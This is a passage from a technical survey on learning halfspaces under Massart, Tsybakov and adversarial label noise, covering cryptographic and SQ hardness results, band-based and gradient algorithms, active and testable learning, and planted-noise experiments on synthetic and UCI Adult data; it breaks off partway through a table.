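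An algorithm outside the SQ model might still have found the hidden direction. In 2022, Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren showed in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that any efficient learner, inside or outside the SQ model, could be used to solve a problem that modern cryptography relies on.

In Learning with Errors (LWE), someone picks a secret list s of m whole numbers and publishes many pairs (x, y). Each x is a random list of m numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each y is the sum of the products of matching entries in x and s, plus a small random error, reduced modulo q. With q = 17, s = (3, 5, 11) and x = (4, 9, 2), the sum is 12 + 45 + 22 = 79, which has remainder 11 when divided by 17, and an error of 1 makes y = 12. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which y is chosen at random.

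Gaussian elimination would find the secret from little more than m pairs if there were no errors, but each step combines several errors, which accumulate until they obscure the answer. Regev and Peikert proved that solving LWE efficiently would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The fastest known algorithm for that lattice problem takes time 2^(O(m)).

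The hardness proof assumes that LWE is almost that hard. Specifically, it assumes that when q is at most a fixed power of m and the errors are of size about √m, then for every constant β below 1, no algorithm running in time 2^(O(m^β)) can solve LWE with a success rate even 2^(−O(m^β)) better than guessing.

### From a hidden secret to a halfspace

The reduction turns unlabeled LWE pairs into labeled examples for a Massart learner. Known techniques first convert LWE to a version in which the coordinates of x lie between 0 and 1, every entry of s is +1 or −1, and y is the inner product of x and s plus a small error, reduced modulo 1. The conversion to labeled examples then has four steps.

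1. Keep only the pairs in which y is close to a chosen value, say 0.3. If there is a secret, the sum of products for every kept x is close to 0.3, 1.3, 2.3 or another number of that form, so the kept points lie on thin parallel sheets perpendicular to s. If y was random, the kept points are spread evenly.
2. Add random whole numbers to the coordinates of each kept x, and rescale, so that the points follow a bell curve. Since the entries of s are whole numbers, this changes the sum of products by a whole number and leaves the sheets intact. Along the direction of s, the points now form a comb.
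3. With probability 1 − η, use a range of y values that produces the positive comb, and attach the label +1. Otherwise use a range that produces the negative comb, and attach −1.
4. Add products of the coordinates as new features, so that the polynomial that separates the combs becomes a halfspace.

Rejecting unsuitable pairs in step 1 creates the periodic pattern without any knowledge of s. If there is a secret, the examples given to the learner come from a halfspace with Massart noise and a tiny OPT. If there is none, the labels are almost independent of the inputs, and no classifier can have an error noticeably below η. A learner that reliably gets an error well below η in the first case would therefore reveal whether there is a secret.

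The LWE errors blur the edges of the teeth. Where the blurred edge of a positive tooth runs into a negative one, both labels are equally likely in a narrow zone, which violates Massart's condition. The construction therefore cuts small gaps into the negative comb to make room for the blur. The remaining overlap occurs too rarely for the learner to detect.

The assumption has to be this strong because of the expansion into features. The polynomial's degree is a little below m, so the number of features N is about 2^(m^β) for some β just below 1. A learner that runs in time polynomial in N may therefore take about that long, and the assumption is just strong enough to rule this out. If the best attack on LWE took time 2^(√m), an efficient learner could exist without contradicting the hardness of LWE.

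By the same arithmetic, an algorithm that takes time exponential in m takes only slightly more than polynomial time in N. The proof therefore does not rule out a learner with lower error that runs in, for example, N^(log N) time, which is still about 10^30 steps for N = 1,000.

### How small the optimal error may be

The cryptographic theorem holds even when OPT is as small as 2^(−(log N)^c), for any constant c below 1. With N = 1,000,000 features, c = 0.9 and base-2 logarithms, this is about 0.000036. Almost every label is then correct, yet no efficient learner can guarantee an error below a constant times η.

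If OPT shrinks faster than 1/N, the problem becomes easy. Suppose there are 1,000 features and one label in a million is wrong. A sample of 10,000 examples then contains no wrong label 99% of the time, and linear programming finds a halfspace that fits it perfectly. Because the sample has 10 examples per feature, this halfspace also has low error on new inputs.

Nasser and Tiegel point out that learning is still easy when OPT is of order log N/N. If 7 labels in 10,000 are wrong, about one in 1,100 samples of 10,000 examples has no errors. A learner can draw a few thousand such samples and run linear programming on each until it finds one it can fit perfectly. The hard cases have OPT as low as 2^(−(log N)^c), which shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/N, so they stop above this easy range, though not far above it.

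### Adversarial noise and Tsybakov noise

Under adversarial noise, the limit is 1/2 instead of η. Daniely's proof, first released as *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), starts from lists of equations that each fix whether the sum of K binary variables is odd or even. No choice of the variables satisfies much more than half of a long random list. Daniely assumed that efficient algorithms cannot distinguish random lists from lists in which nearly all the equations can hold at once. A proof from the more familiar assumption that P differs from NP would be preferable, but Daniely considered one unlikely without a breakthrough in complexity theory.

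*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) replaced Daniely's assumption with the hardness of lattice problems. If these problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 by any inverse polynomial amount, even when some halfspace has an error that tends to zero. The advantage is that lattice problems need to be hard only in the worst case, while Daniely's equations must be hard to analyze when chosen at random.

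Tiegel's data also consist of two combs. Half of the examples are positive, and the negative ones lie on teeth midway between the positive teeth, all the way out into the tails. The polynomial can follow this alternation for only a limited number of teeth. Beyond them it gives one fixed answer, which is wrong on every second tooth. Adversarial noise permits a flip rate of 1 on those teeth because so few examples fall in the tails, whereas Massart noise limits the flip rate at every point.

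A Massart adversary must give both labels the same teeth in the tails, with the target's label in the majority by at least 1 − η to η. In Nasser and Tiegel's construction, the two combs coincide in the tails, so the proportion of labels there equals the proportion in the whole data set. A learner can then always answer with the majority label and be wrong only a fraction η of the time, without knowing anything about the hidden direction. If the noise bound is exactly 1/2, this advantage disappears, and learning under Massart noise is as hard for SQ algorithms as learning under adversarial noise.

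Adversarial noise is less damaging when the inputs are Gaussian. Tiegel shows that getting within ε of OPT then takes roughly d^(1/ε²) time in d dimensions, which nearly matches the running time of a known algorithm. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) proves a related bound for halfspaces whose hyperplane passes through the origin. Both results assume the subexponential hardness of LWE.

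For Tsybakov noise without assumptions about the inputs, a strong hardness result follows from the Massart one. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, the Tsybakov condition allows at most a fraction t of the inputs to have a flip rate of 1/2 − t or more. If 0.1% of the inputs have a flip rate of 0.499 and the rest have a flip rate of 0, the condition holds for every t. This is also Massart noise with a bound of 0.499, and its flip rates are all 0 or 0.499, as in Nasser and Tiegel's theorem.

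They let the number of features go to infinity and the noisy share shrink at the rate the theorem allows, and conclude that no efficient SQ algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing. This holds even though OPT tends to zero and a number of examples polynomial in N and 1/ε would suffice with unlimited computing time. The argument works for any α bounded away from 1. The good sample sizes described earlier for Tsybakov noise therefore do not lead to efficient algorithms unless something is known about the inputs.

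### How far the proofs reach

The cryptographic theorem rules out efficient learners with error below cη, for some small unspecified constant c. If c were 0.1, an efficient learner with an error of 0.03 under a noise bound of 0.2 would not contradict it. The SQ theorem does rule out such a learner, unless the learner works differently from all known ones. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* lists raising c to 1 as an open problem, and no later proof appears to have done so. The exact comb of Nasser and Tiegel doesn't carry over directly to the cryptographic proof, because its teeth are far narrower than the blur from LWE errors.

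Its assumption has not become weaker either. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026) still builds on the same kind of assumption for other learning problems. Recent attacks have come closer to it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, for Module-LWE, a structured variant of LWE that underlies two encryption standards. According to Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026), the algorithm is faster in theory than experts had thought possible, but a group of cryptographers estimates that it would need absurd amounts of computation at the sizes now in use.

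The Massart proof uses LWE without that extra structure, so the attack does not automatically apply. A quantum attack alone would also not give a learner for ordinary computers. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive another attack, which depends on an unproven theorem about tensor networks. When the errors are small and bounded, the attack's running time is about 2^(m/√log m). This is less than exponential but more than 2^(m^β) for every β below 1, so it would not refute the assumption even if the theorem holds. For errors of size √m, as in the Massart proof, the derived running time is not subexponential.

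All of these proofs describe how difficulty grows with the number of features, and say little about any particular size. Nasser and Tiegel's theorem applies once the quantity

log N / ((log log N)³ · log(1/OPT))

exceeds some large constant. With natural logarithms and an OPT of 0.01, it stays below 1 from a dozen features upward until N is a number with nearly 900 digits. A more economical proof might reach practical sizes, but this one gives no direct evidence that a data set with 1,000 features is hard.

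The hard inputs are unusual. They are Gaussian vectors with a comb-shaped distribution along one secret direction, expanded into all products of their coordinates up to a high degree. A real data set is unlikely to look like this by accident, so an algorithm may well do better than η on it. The proofs exclude only a guarantee that covers every possible data set. The exception is the bound of Chen and colleagues, which holds for uniform inputs but concerns only the last small gap to OPT. For Gaussian inputs, efficient algorithms reach OPT if the hyperplane passes through the origin. For other hyperplanes, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) reports that time d^(Θ(log(1/ε))) is required in the SQ model.

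## Proofs that assume a known input distribution: reaching the best possible error

The hard data sets of the previous section hide a comb-shaped pattern in the inputs. An adversary who controls only the labels cannot create this pattern if the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere. For such inputs, and for hyperplanes through the origin, efficient algorithms reach an error of OPT + ε under any noise bound below 1/2. Their clean error is at most ε/h, so with enough data they get arbitrarily close to the target function.

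### Angles instead of errors

If two halfspaces have hyperplanes through the origin and an angle θ between their weight vectors, they disagree on two opposite wedges of angle θ in the plane containing those vectors. When the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere, every direction in this plane is equally likely, so the halfspaces disagree on a share 2θ/2π = θ/π of the inputs. If one halfspace is the target, this share is the other's clean error, and a clean error of 1% corresponds to an angle of 1.8 degrees. By the identity from the first section, the excess error lies between h · θ/π and θ/π, so the learner only has to find the target's direction.

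An even spread also keeps most inputs away from any given hyperplane. Only 0.8% of Gaussian inputs lie within 0.01 of it. In the examples where convex surrogates failed, by contrast, the misclassified inputs could lie so close to the hyperplane that they barely affected the loss.

Many of the results cover all isotropic log-concave distributions. A distribution is isotropic if it has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a ball or cube. For these distributions, clean error is still proportional to the angle, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

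Even with Gaussian inputs, simple methods fail under Massart noise. One of them uses the average of y · x over the examples as the weight vector. Under RCN, this average points in the target's direction. But suppose the target is the sign of the second coordinate x₂, and an adversary sets the flip rate to 0.2 where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and to 0 elsewhere. The average is then proportional to (−0.25, 1), which is 14 degrees from the target's direction. This gives a clean error of 7.8%, which more data does not reduce.

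Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* that averaging has this weakness when the inputs are uniform over a ball. They proved the same of minimizing the hinge loss, a standard convex surrogate that penalizes every example unless it is on the correct side by at least a distance τ. For every τ, there is a Massart distribution on which minimizing this loss over all inputs leaves an excess error that does not vanish.

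### Minimizing the loss in a shrinking band

The same work gave the first polynomial-time algorithm to reach OPT + ε under Massart noise, for inputs uniform over a ball. It starts from a halfspace within about 7 degrees of the target. In each round, it keeps only the inputs in a narrow band around the current hyperplane and minimizes the hinge loss on them over vectors within a set angle of the current normal vector. It narrows the band and the angle after each round.

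The band works because a candidate close to the target rarely disagrees with it far from the hyperplane, so nearly all the remaining mistakes are inside the band. The band holds so few inputs that a small constant error there is enough to improve the angle. As with the 2019 algorithm, the noise bound still holds on the data that remains, here the inputs inside the band. Adversarial noise can be concentrated in the band, which is why the same method, in its original form, guaranteed only a constant multiple of OPT.

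Flipped labels in the band pull the minimizer away from the target, and the proof bounds this effect only if no flip rate exceeds 1.8 × 10^(−6). Each round shrinks the angle by one part in 10^8, so reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 460 million rounds.

A year later, *Learning and 1-bit Compressed Sensing under Asymmetric Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, 2016) extended the guarantee to every isotropic log-concave distribution and any fixed noise bound below 1/2 by fitting polynomials in the band. The paper also treated targets that use only t of the d features, where the number of examples needed grows with t but only logarithmically with d.

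For a fixed noise bound η, the running time is polynomial in d, but the exponent depends on η. Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Revisiting Perceptron*, give the exponent for uniform inputs as order 1/(1 − 2η)⁴, which is 625 at η = 0.4, before constants. For log-concave inputs, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions*, give an exponent that is itself exponential in a power of 1/(1 − 2η).

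### A loss whose flat points are all good

Two 2017 methods removed this dependence for uniform inputs on a sphere. Yan and Zhang's method, which also needs fewer labels, is described later in this section. *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Zhang, Liang and Charikar, 2017) presents the other, which minimizes the number of mistakes directly. It smooths the error by averaging it over small random changes to w, then runs gradient descent with random noise added to each step so that the search can escape shallow local minima. It needs about d⁴/ε⁴ examples and runs in polynomial time, but Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) put that time at order d^13.5/ε^16 or more. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01 that is at least about 10^59 operations, which a 2019 refinement reduced to about 10^39.

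The 2020 algorithm also smooths the number of mistakes, and its proof shows that random noise is unnecessary. The loss of w on an example (x, y), for w of length 1, is

S(−y · (w·x)), where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t/σ)).

S is close to 0 for a confident correct answer and close to 1 for a confident wrong one, and it rises between these values over a distance of order σ. As σ shrinks, the average loss approaches the error. This loss is not convex, so gradient descent might stop at a bad classifier where the slope is zero. The theorem shows that if σ is small enough, the slope is near zero only at vectors close to the target vector or to its exact opposite.

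A simplified loss that rises linearly over a band of total width σ shows why. Only inputs in the band, where |w·x| ≤ σ/2, affect its gradient. Let w = (0, 1) in the plane, and let the target be w rotated by an angle θ. Then x₁ is the position along w's hyperplane and x₂ is the distance from it. Each input in the band pushes w towards the side indicated by its label, with a force proportional to |x₁|. Averaged over the label, the force is proportional to |x₁|(1 − 2η(x)).

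In most of the band, the sign of x₁ determines the correct label, and the push turns w towards the target. The exceptions are two small triangles between the centre and the target's hyperplane, where |x₁| is less than |x₂|/tan θ and pushes turn w the wrong way. The worst an adversary can do is leave the triangles clean and add as much noise as possible everywhere else.

For Gaussian inputs, a noise bound of 0.4, an angle θ of 10 degrees and σ = tan θ = 0.176, the band holds 7% of the inputs, and a tenth of those are in the triangles. Averaged over inputs in the band, the right-way push is 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.156 and the wrong-way push is 0.016, because inputs in the triangles are rare and close to the centre. With σ = 2, the triangles are much larger, the right-way push is 0.100 and the wrong-way push is 0.297, so the adversary can turn w away from the target. The band must therefore be narrow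 compared with the angle the learner wants to reach.

The other d − 2 dimensions do not matter, because the relevant part of the slope lies in the plane of w and the target, where the flip rate still cannot exceed η. The proof needs only that in every two-dimensional projection the density stays above a constant near the origin and below a constant everywhere. The lower bound ensures that enough inputs fall in the band, and the upper bound limits how many fall in the triangles. Log-concave distributions satisfy both conditions. If the distribution can be arbitrary, the 2019 constructions give every loss of this kind a bad stationary point.

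With this result, the algorithm is short.

1. Start from any vector w of length 1, and set σ proportional to ε and to the square root of 1 − 2η, up to logarithms.
2. Draw an example (x, y), add s · y · S′(w·x) · (x − (w·x)w) to w, where s is a small step size and S′ is the slope of S, and rescale w to length 1.
3. Repeat step 2 for the planned number of steps, and store every vector together with its opposite.
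4. Test all the stored vectors on fresh examples and output the one with the fewest mistakes.

S′ is large only near 0, so examples far from the hyperplane have almost no effect. The list includes the opposite vectors because the slope is also zero at the opposite of the target, where gradient descent may stop.

For log-concave inputs, the algorithm needs about d/ε⁴ examples, times a power of 1/(1 − 2η). The factor of 1/ε⁴ comes from the narrow band of width σ. The gradient from a single example can have squared length of order d/σ², and the slope can change at a rate of 1/σ². The number of steps grows with the product of these, d/σ⁴. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, d/ε⁴ is 10^10 examples, and at a noise bound of η = 0.2 the proof's factor of 1/(1 − 2η)^10 multiplies this by 165.

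With minor changes, the algorithm also handles flip rates that rise to 1/2 at the target hyperplane, provided they stay below 1/2 − c · |w·x| for some constant c, where w is now the target vector. This includes logistic regression with bounded inputs. Zhang, Liang and Charikar had allowed the same kind of noise for inputs on the sphere.

| Year | Work | Inputs | Flip rates | Examples or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
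| 2015 | Awasthi and colleagues | Uniform over a ball | At most 1.8 × 10^(−6) | Polynomial |
| 2016 | Awasthi and colleagues | Log-concave | At most a constant below 1/2 | Polynomial, with a power that depends on the bound |
| 2017 | Zhang, Liang and Charikar | Uniform on a sphere | Below 1/2, up to 1/2 at the hyperplane | d⁴/ε⁴ examples |
| 2017 | Yan and Zhang | Uniform on a sphere | At most η < 1/2 | d/((1 − 2η)³ε) examples, time d times that |
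| 2020 | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Log-concave and others | At most η < 1/2 | d/ε⁴ examples, times a power of 1/(1 − 2η) |

### Active learning: choosing which inputs to label

In many applications, labels are much harder to get than inputs. An active learner draws unlabeled inputs and requests labels for only some of them. It can use the shrinking bands to choose which ones, because far from the current hyperplane the target almost certainly agrees with the current halfspace, so a label there adds little. The 2015 algorithm already does this, requesting about d² labels per round, and the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε).

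Yan and Zhang brought the number of labels close to the minimum. Their algorithm changes the Perceptron in two ways. It asks for a label only if b/2 ≤ w·x ≤ b, where b is the current band width. If the label is −1, so that w appears to be wrong, the update is

w ← w − 2(w·x)x.

Inputs have length 1, so the update reflects w in the hyperplane perpendicular to x and leaves its length unchanged. If u is the target vector, the update changes the cosine of the angle between w and u by −2(w·x)(u·x). When the target labels x as −1, the update happens with probability 1 − η(x), and the angle shrinks because u·x is negative. When the target labels x as +1, the update happens only if the label was flipped, which has probability η(x), and the angle grows.

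In a band that is narrow compared with θ/√d, about half the inputs lie on each side of the target hyperplane, at similar distances. The gains then outweigh the losses by a factor of at least (1 − η)/η on average. The band has a lower limit of b/2 because the change in angle is proportional to w·x, so labeling an input with w·x near zero would barely change the angle.

Halving the angle takes about d/(1 − 2η)² labels, however small the angle already is. The total for a clean error of ε is therefore about

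d/(1 − 2η)² · ln(1/ε),

up to smaller logarithms, and Yan and Zhang proved that no active learner can do better than this order. With 100 dimensions, a noise bound of 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,300 labels, ignoring constants. ERM, which needs a label for every example it draws, takes about d/((1 − 2η)²ε), or 28,000. At ε = 0.001 the two figures are 1,900 and 280,000.

The saving applies only to labels. As the band narrows, the learner must discard more inputs to find one inside it, and needs about d/((1 − 2η)³ε) unlabeled inputs, or 46,000 for ε = 0.01. A passive version of the algorithm, which receives a label with every input, needs that many labeled examples.

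### Hyperplanes that miss the origin

A classifier for a rare disease outputs −1 for most inputs, so its hyperplane does not pass through the centre of the data. Adding a constant coordinate to each input, which removed the threshold in the distribution-free setting, does not help here because the resulting inputs are no longer Gaussian.

The computation needed depends on γ, the share of inputs in the smaller class. For any fixed noise bound below 1/2, *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that reaches OPT + ε in time d^(O(log(1/γ))), times a power of 1/ε. If γ is below ε, always predicting the larger class is enough. The paper also proves that an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or queries with a tolerance of d^(−Ω(log(1/γ))), which take about d^(Ω(log(1/γ)))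 examples to answer.

The lower bound depends on which averages an adversary can make uninformative about the target. Let p be a polynomial whose average over the inputs is 0. If the labels were independent of the inputs, the average of p(x) · y would also be 0. If p has the same sign as the target function everywhere, the average of p(x) · y equals the average of |p(x)| · (1 − 2η(x)). This is positive whatever the adversary does, so it always distinguishes the labels from ones independent of the inputs.

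For a hyperplane through the origin, the degree-1 polynomial p(x) = w·x has the right sign everywhere and an average of 0. Suppose instead that the target is +1 when z = w·x is at least 1, which is true of 16% of Gaussian inputs. The polynomial z − 1 has the right sign but an average of −1. The cubic (z − 1)(z + 1)² has both properties, since it changes sign only at z = 1 and its average is 0. Beyond a threshold of 1, no cubic has both, and the necessary degree keeps growing, roughly as log(1/γ). The adversary can choose flip rates that make every average below that degree match the average for random labels. In d dimensions there are about d^k different averages of degree k, so the computation needed grows with the degree.

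The algorithm builds on the game described earlier, in which an opponent reweights the inputs to expose a bad halfspace. If the current guess has vector w and threshold t, the learner has to find a non-negative weight function T that makes the average of T(x) · y · (w·x − t) negative.

Suppose the target is +1 only when z ≥ 3, which happens 0.13% of the time, and the current guess is always −1. Weighting each input by e^(4z) in effect moves the centre of the bell curve to 4, so 84% of the weight falls on positive inputs. Even if the adversary flips 20% of positive labels and no negative ones, the +1 labels carry clearly more weight than the −1 labels, which shows that the guess is wrong.

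Searching for the right direction of such an exponential is a hard non-convex problem, so the learner instead uses the square of a polynomial of degree about log(1/γ), restricted to a thin strip around the current hyperplane. The Taylor series of the exponential shows that a good polynomial exists, and the learner can find one by computing eigenvalues.

### When some labels are coin tosses

Annotators sometimes guess on the hardest cases, which makes the flip rate 1/2 there. If they guess on 5% of the inputs and are right about the rest, OPT is only 2.5%, but no noise bound below 1/2 holds. The algorithms described so far need resources that grow with a power of 1/(1 − 2η), so they guarantee nothing when η = 1/2. Massart and Nédélec's condition allows a gap of zero, and the noise model then requires only that the target function be the best possible classifier. The goal in this case should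 be low error, since any answer is equally good on an input with flip rate 1/2.

For Gaussian inputs, the same 2021 work gave an algorithm that reaches OPT + ε from d^(O(log(1/ε))) examples, whether or not the hyperplane passes through the origin. Even with flip rates of 1/2, some polynomial of degree about log(1/ε) correlates with the labels. The learner uses all averages up to that degree to compute a small subspace that contains a noticeable part of the target vector, then picks a random direction in it. This improves the current guess with probability about 1/3. The learner needs many successful steps in a row, so it restarts often, which multiplies the running time by 2^(poly(1/ε)).

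The number of examples is close to optimal for SQ algorithms, even for hyperplanes through the origin. An adversary can set the flip rate to 1/2 everywhere except in a thin strip that misses the origin. Within the strip, the target looks like a halfspace with a rare class, so the lower bound for such halfspaces applies.

Learning under adversarial noise takes far more computation with the same Gaussian inputs. The table omits constants in the exponents and factors that do not depend on d.

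| Noise, Gaussian inputs | Cost of reaching OPT + ε | Exponent of d for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound below 1/2, hyperplane through the origin | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | A constant |
| Fixed bound below 1/2, smaller class has share γ | d^(Θ(log(1/γ))) | 4.6 if γ = 0.01 |
| Bound equal to 1/2 | d^(Θ(log(1/ε))) | 4.6 |
| Adversarial | d^(Θ(1/ε²)) | 10,000 |

For log-concave inputs, polynomial-time algorithms exist under adversarial noise, but they guarantee only an error of a constant times OPT, plus ε. This is much weaker than OPT + ε, because the learned classifier's disagreement with the best halfspace can be as large as OPT, and more data does not reduce it. The 2021 work shows that when the noise bound exceeds 1/2, learning becomes equivalent to learning under adversarial noise.

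### Tsybakov noise

If the flip rate can be 1/2 on any share of the inputs, learning takes d^(log(1/ε)) time. The Tsybakov condition limits the share of inputs with flip rates near 1/2, which makes polynomial time possible again, at least for hyperplanes through the origin.

Before 2020 the only known method was to treat Tsybakov noise as adversarial. The learner then needs an excess error of order ε^(1/α) to guarantee a clean error of ε. For α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this excess error is about 0.0001, and under Gaussian inputs the exponent of d is about 10^8.

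*Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) explains why bands are not enough under this noise. In the band around a wrong vector w, an adversary can raise the flip rates of the inputs that push w towards the target, bringing the rates closer to 1/2 the nearer the inputs are to w's hyperplane. When α = 1/4, the Tsybakov condition allows flip rates that differ from 1/2 by only about the cube of the distance to w's hyperplane. If the learner makes the band ten times narrower, the wrong-way push from the triangles becomes 100 times weaker but the right-way push becomes 1,000 times weaker, so narrowing the band eventually makes matters worse.

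Their June 2020 solution searches for a weight T that exposes the mistake, as in the previous two sections. It uses squares of polynomials and runs in time d^(O(log²(1/ε)/α²)). With α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is about 85 before constants, which is far below 10^8 but still impractical.

In October of the same year, *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020) replaced the polynomials with a much simpler weight. Each input in a certain slice gets weight 1 divided by its distance from w's hyperplane, and all other inputs get weight 0. A direction v and four thresholds determine the slice. If v points from w towards the target, the slice contains mainly inputs that w misclassifies.

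The learner does not know the right direction, so it starts with a random v, whose correlation with the right direction is about 1/√d in d dimensions. Whenever the learner cannot use the current v to show that w is suboptimal, a Perceptron-like update provably brings v closer to the right direction, so v must work after a limited number of updates.

This takes (d/ε)^(O(1/α)) examples for a broad class of distributions. For log-concave inputs, a better starting direction reduces the number to a fixed power of d times (A/ε)^(O(1/α²)), where A is the constant in the Tsybakov condition. Any learner needs at least about d/ε^(1/α) examples, so the exponent must grow with 1/α, but the bound for log-concave inputs has 1/α² in the exponent instead.

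### Testing the data before trusting the classifier

Every guarantee in this section depends on an assumption about the inputs. If a data set violates it, the algorithm still returns a halfspace, and nothing in its output warns the user. Testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, adds such a warning. The algorithm either rejects the data or accepts it and outputs a classifier, and it must satisfy two requirements:

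- **Soundness:** whatever the distribution, the probability that it accepts and outputs a classifier with error above OPT + ε is at most δ.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs and the noise satisfy the assumptions, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The test only has to check the properties that the guarantee uses, not exact normality, which cannot be tested from a finite sample. For Massart noise these include properties of the labels, so the test also has to detect some violations of the noise bound.

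For Gaussian inputs and hyperplanes through the origin, a 2025 algorithm does this in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for a fixed noise bound. In February 2026, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* extended this to all hyperplanes. With β = 1 − 2η, the number of examples is

d^(Õ(1/β²) · polylog(min(1/γ, 1/ε))) · poly(1/ε),

where Õ hides logarithms and polylog stands for a power of the logarithm. The running time is polynomial in this number. For a fixed noise bound this is close to the d^(Θ(log(1/ε))) that learning without a test requires.

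The algorithm first runs the 2021 learner to get a candidate h, then looks for evidence that another halfspace could have lower error. Such a halfspace would have to be right more often than h on the inputs where the two disagree. If h is the target and the noise bound holds, no halfspace can do this, because h(x) · y averages at least 1 − 2η on every part of the input space. Checking every halfspace would take too long, so the algorithm cuts the space into thin strips parallel to h's hyperplane and makes three checks. First, each strip must contain the share of inputs expected under a Gaussian. Second, the low-degree moments of the inputs within each strip must be close to those of a Gaussian. Third, the average of h(x) · y, weighted by the square of any low-degree polynomial, must be about as large as the noise bound implies.

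Within a strip, a rival disagrees with h on one side of a single hyperplane. The proof bounds the indicator of that side above and below by two low-degree polynomials that are close on average. The last check covers the upper polynomial and the second check covers the difference between the two, so together they cover every rival at once.

When the noise bound is close to 1/2, testable learning is much harder than learning without the test. The factor 1/β² in the exponent is about 3 at a noise bound of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4. The same work proved that SQ algorithms for testable learning cannot avoid this dependence, even for hyperplanes very close to the origin. Without the test, the complexity for hyperplanes through the origin is only polynomial in 1/β.

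Completeness also covers only Gaussian inputs. The tester may reject a real data set even when the learner has found an excellent classifier, so a rejection gives little information about the classifier. An acceptance is informative for any data, because soundness does not depend on the assumptions.

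## Experiments with deliberately planted label errors

Researchers plant label errors by taking labels they believe are correct, choosing a flip rate for each input, and flipping labels at random at those rates. Because they keep the original labels and know every flip rate, they can measure clean error directly and check whether every rate stays within a bound below one half. Each experiment shows what happens only on the data set tested, unlike a proof, which covers every data set that meets its assumptions.

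### Two clusters and a misleading direction

In 2020, Chen and colleagues used planted Massart noise to test FilterTron, their algorithm that trains on the slab where the current halfspace does worst. They compared it with logistic regression, gradient descent on the LeakyReLU loss over all inputs, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn more complex boundaries than a halfspace.

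In the first experiment, the inputs are points in the plane, drawn with equal probability from two Gaussian clusters centred at the origin. One is round, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The other is long and flat, with standard deviations of 2.8 horizontally and 0.15 vertically, and it tilts slightly upwards to the right. The adversary flips labels with probability η, but only at points more than 0.3 above the horizontal axis. These points make up 38% of the round cluster and 2.6% of the flat one, so the average flip rate, OPT, is about 0.2η.

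Chen and colleagues tested noise bounds from 0.05 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. For each bound, they ran 50 trials, each time drawing 1,000 training points and 250 test points. They added noise to the test labels as well, because their theorems concern error on noisy labels. They then repeated the experiments with RCN at the same rates. Their plots show that all the methods performed similarly under RCN, especially at high rates. Under Massart noise, logistic regression and the LeakyReLU method had much higher error than FilterTron, while the random forest did well.

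Chen and colleagues explain that the clean labels lie mostly at right angles to the target vector and create a spurious correlation. This fits a target that labels each point by the sign of its vertical coordinate. The paper prints the target as (1, 0), the horizontal direction, but it probably swaps the coordinates, because with that target the flips would hardly tilt the learned hyperplane. Because the flat cluster is tilted, the sign of the horizontal coordinate matches the correct label for 57% of its points. This correlation is weak, but horizontal coordinates there are about 18 times as large as vertical ones, and the LeakyReLU loss gives more weight to points farther from the hyperplane.

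The round cluster normally outweighs this misleading clue, but the adversary's flips weaken the evidence from the round cluster and leave the clue almost intact. With η = λ = 0.45 and unlimited data, the minimizer of the LeakyReLU loss is about 24 degrees from the target and mislabels 26% of the inputs, mostly in the flat cluster, although OPT is only 9%. RCN at 0.45 weakens both kinds of evidence by the same factor, so the minimizer is the target.

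The theorem for FilterTron did not guarantee success here. Gaussian inputs have no margin, and at the experiment's ε of 0.05, the factor 1/ε⁵ in the sample bound is 3.2 million, while there were only 1,000 training examples. The result suggests that the bound is very pessimistic. It does not show that a Massart guarantee is necessary in practice, since the random forest has none. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a more elaborate example would separate FilterTron from the random forest.

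### Noise outside a group, errors inside it

The second experiment used the UCI Adult data set, which has 14 attributes, such as age, education and race, for 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Chen and colleagues left the labels of one target group unchanged and flipped everyone else's with probability η, for η from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1. They did this separately for African Americans, women and immigrants, with five-fold cross-validation and five repetitions.

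They measured accuracy on the whole noisy test set and on the high earners in the target group, whose labels they had not flipped.

Overall accuracy was very similar for all four methods. But in each of the three target groups, FilterTron recognized a noticeably larger share of the high earners than logistic regression or the LeakyReLU method did, and about as many as the random forest. The LeakyReLU method also missed more high earners outside the target group than any other method.

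Logistic regression and the LeakyReLU method can get worse on a group whose labels are all correct. This happens because most people in the data have low incomes, so random flips create more false high earners than false low earners. The table gives the shares before and after the flips, calculated from the group sizes that Chen and colleagues report.

| Target group | Share of the data | High earners in the group | High earners outside it | Labeled as high earners outside it, η = 0.4 |
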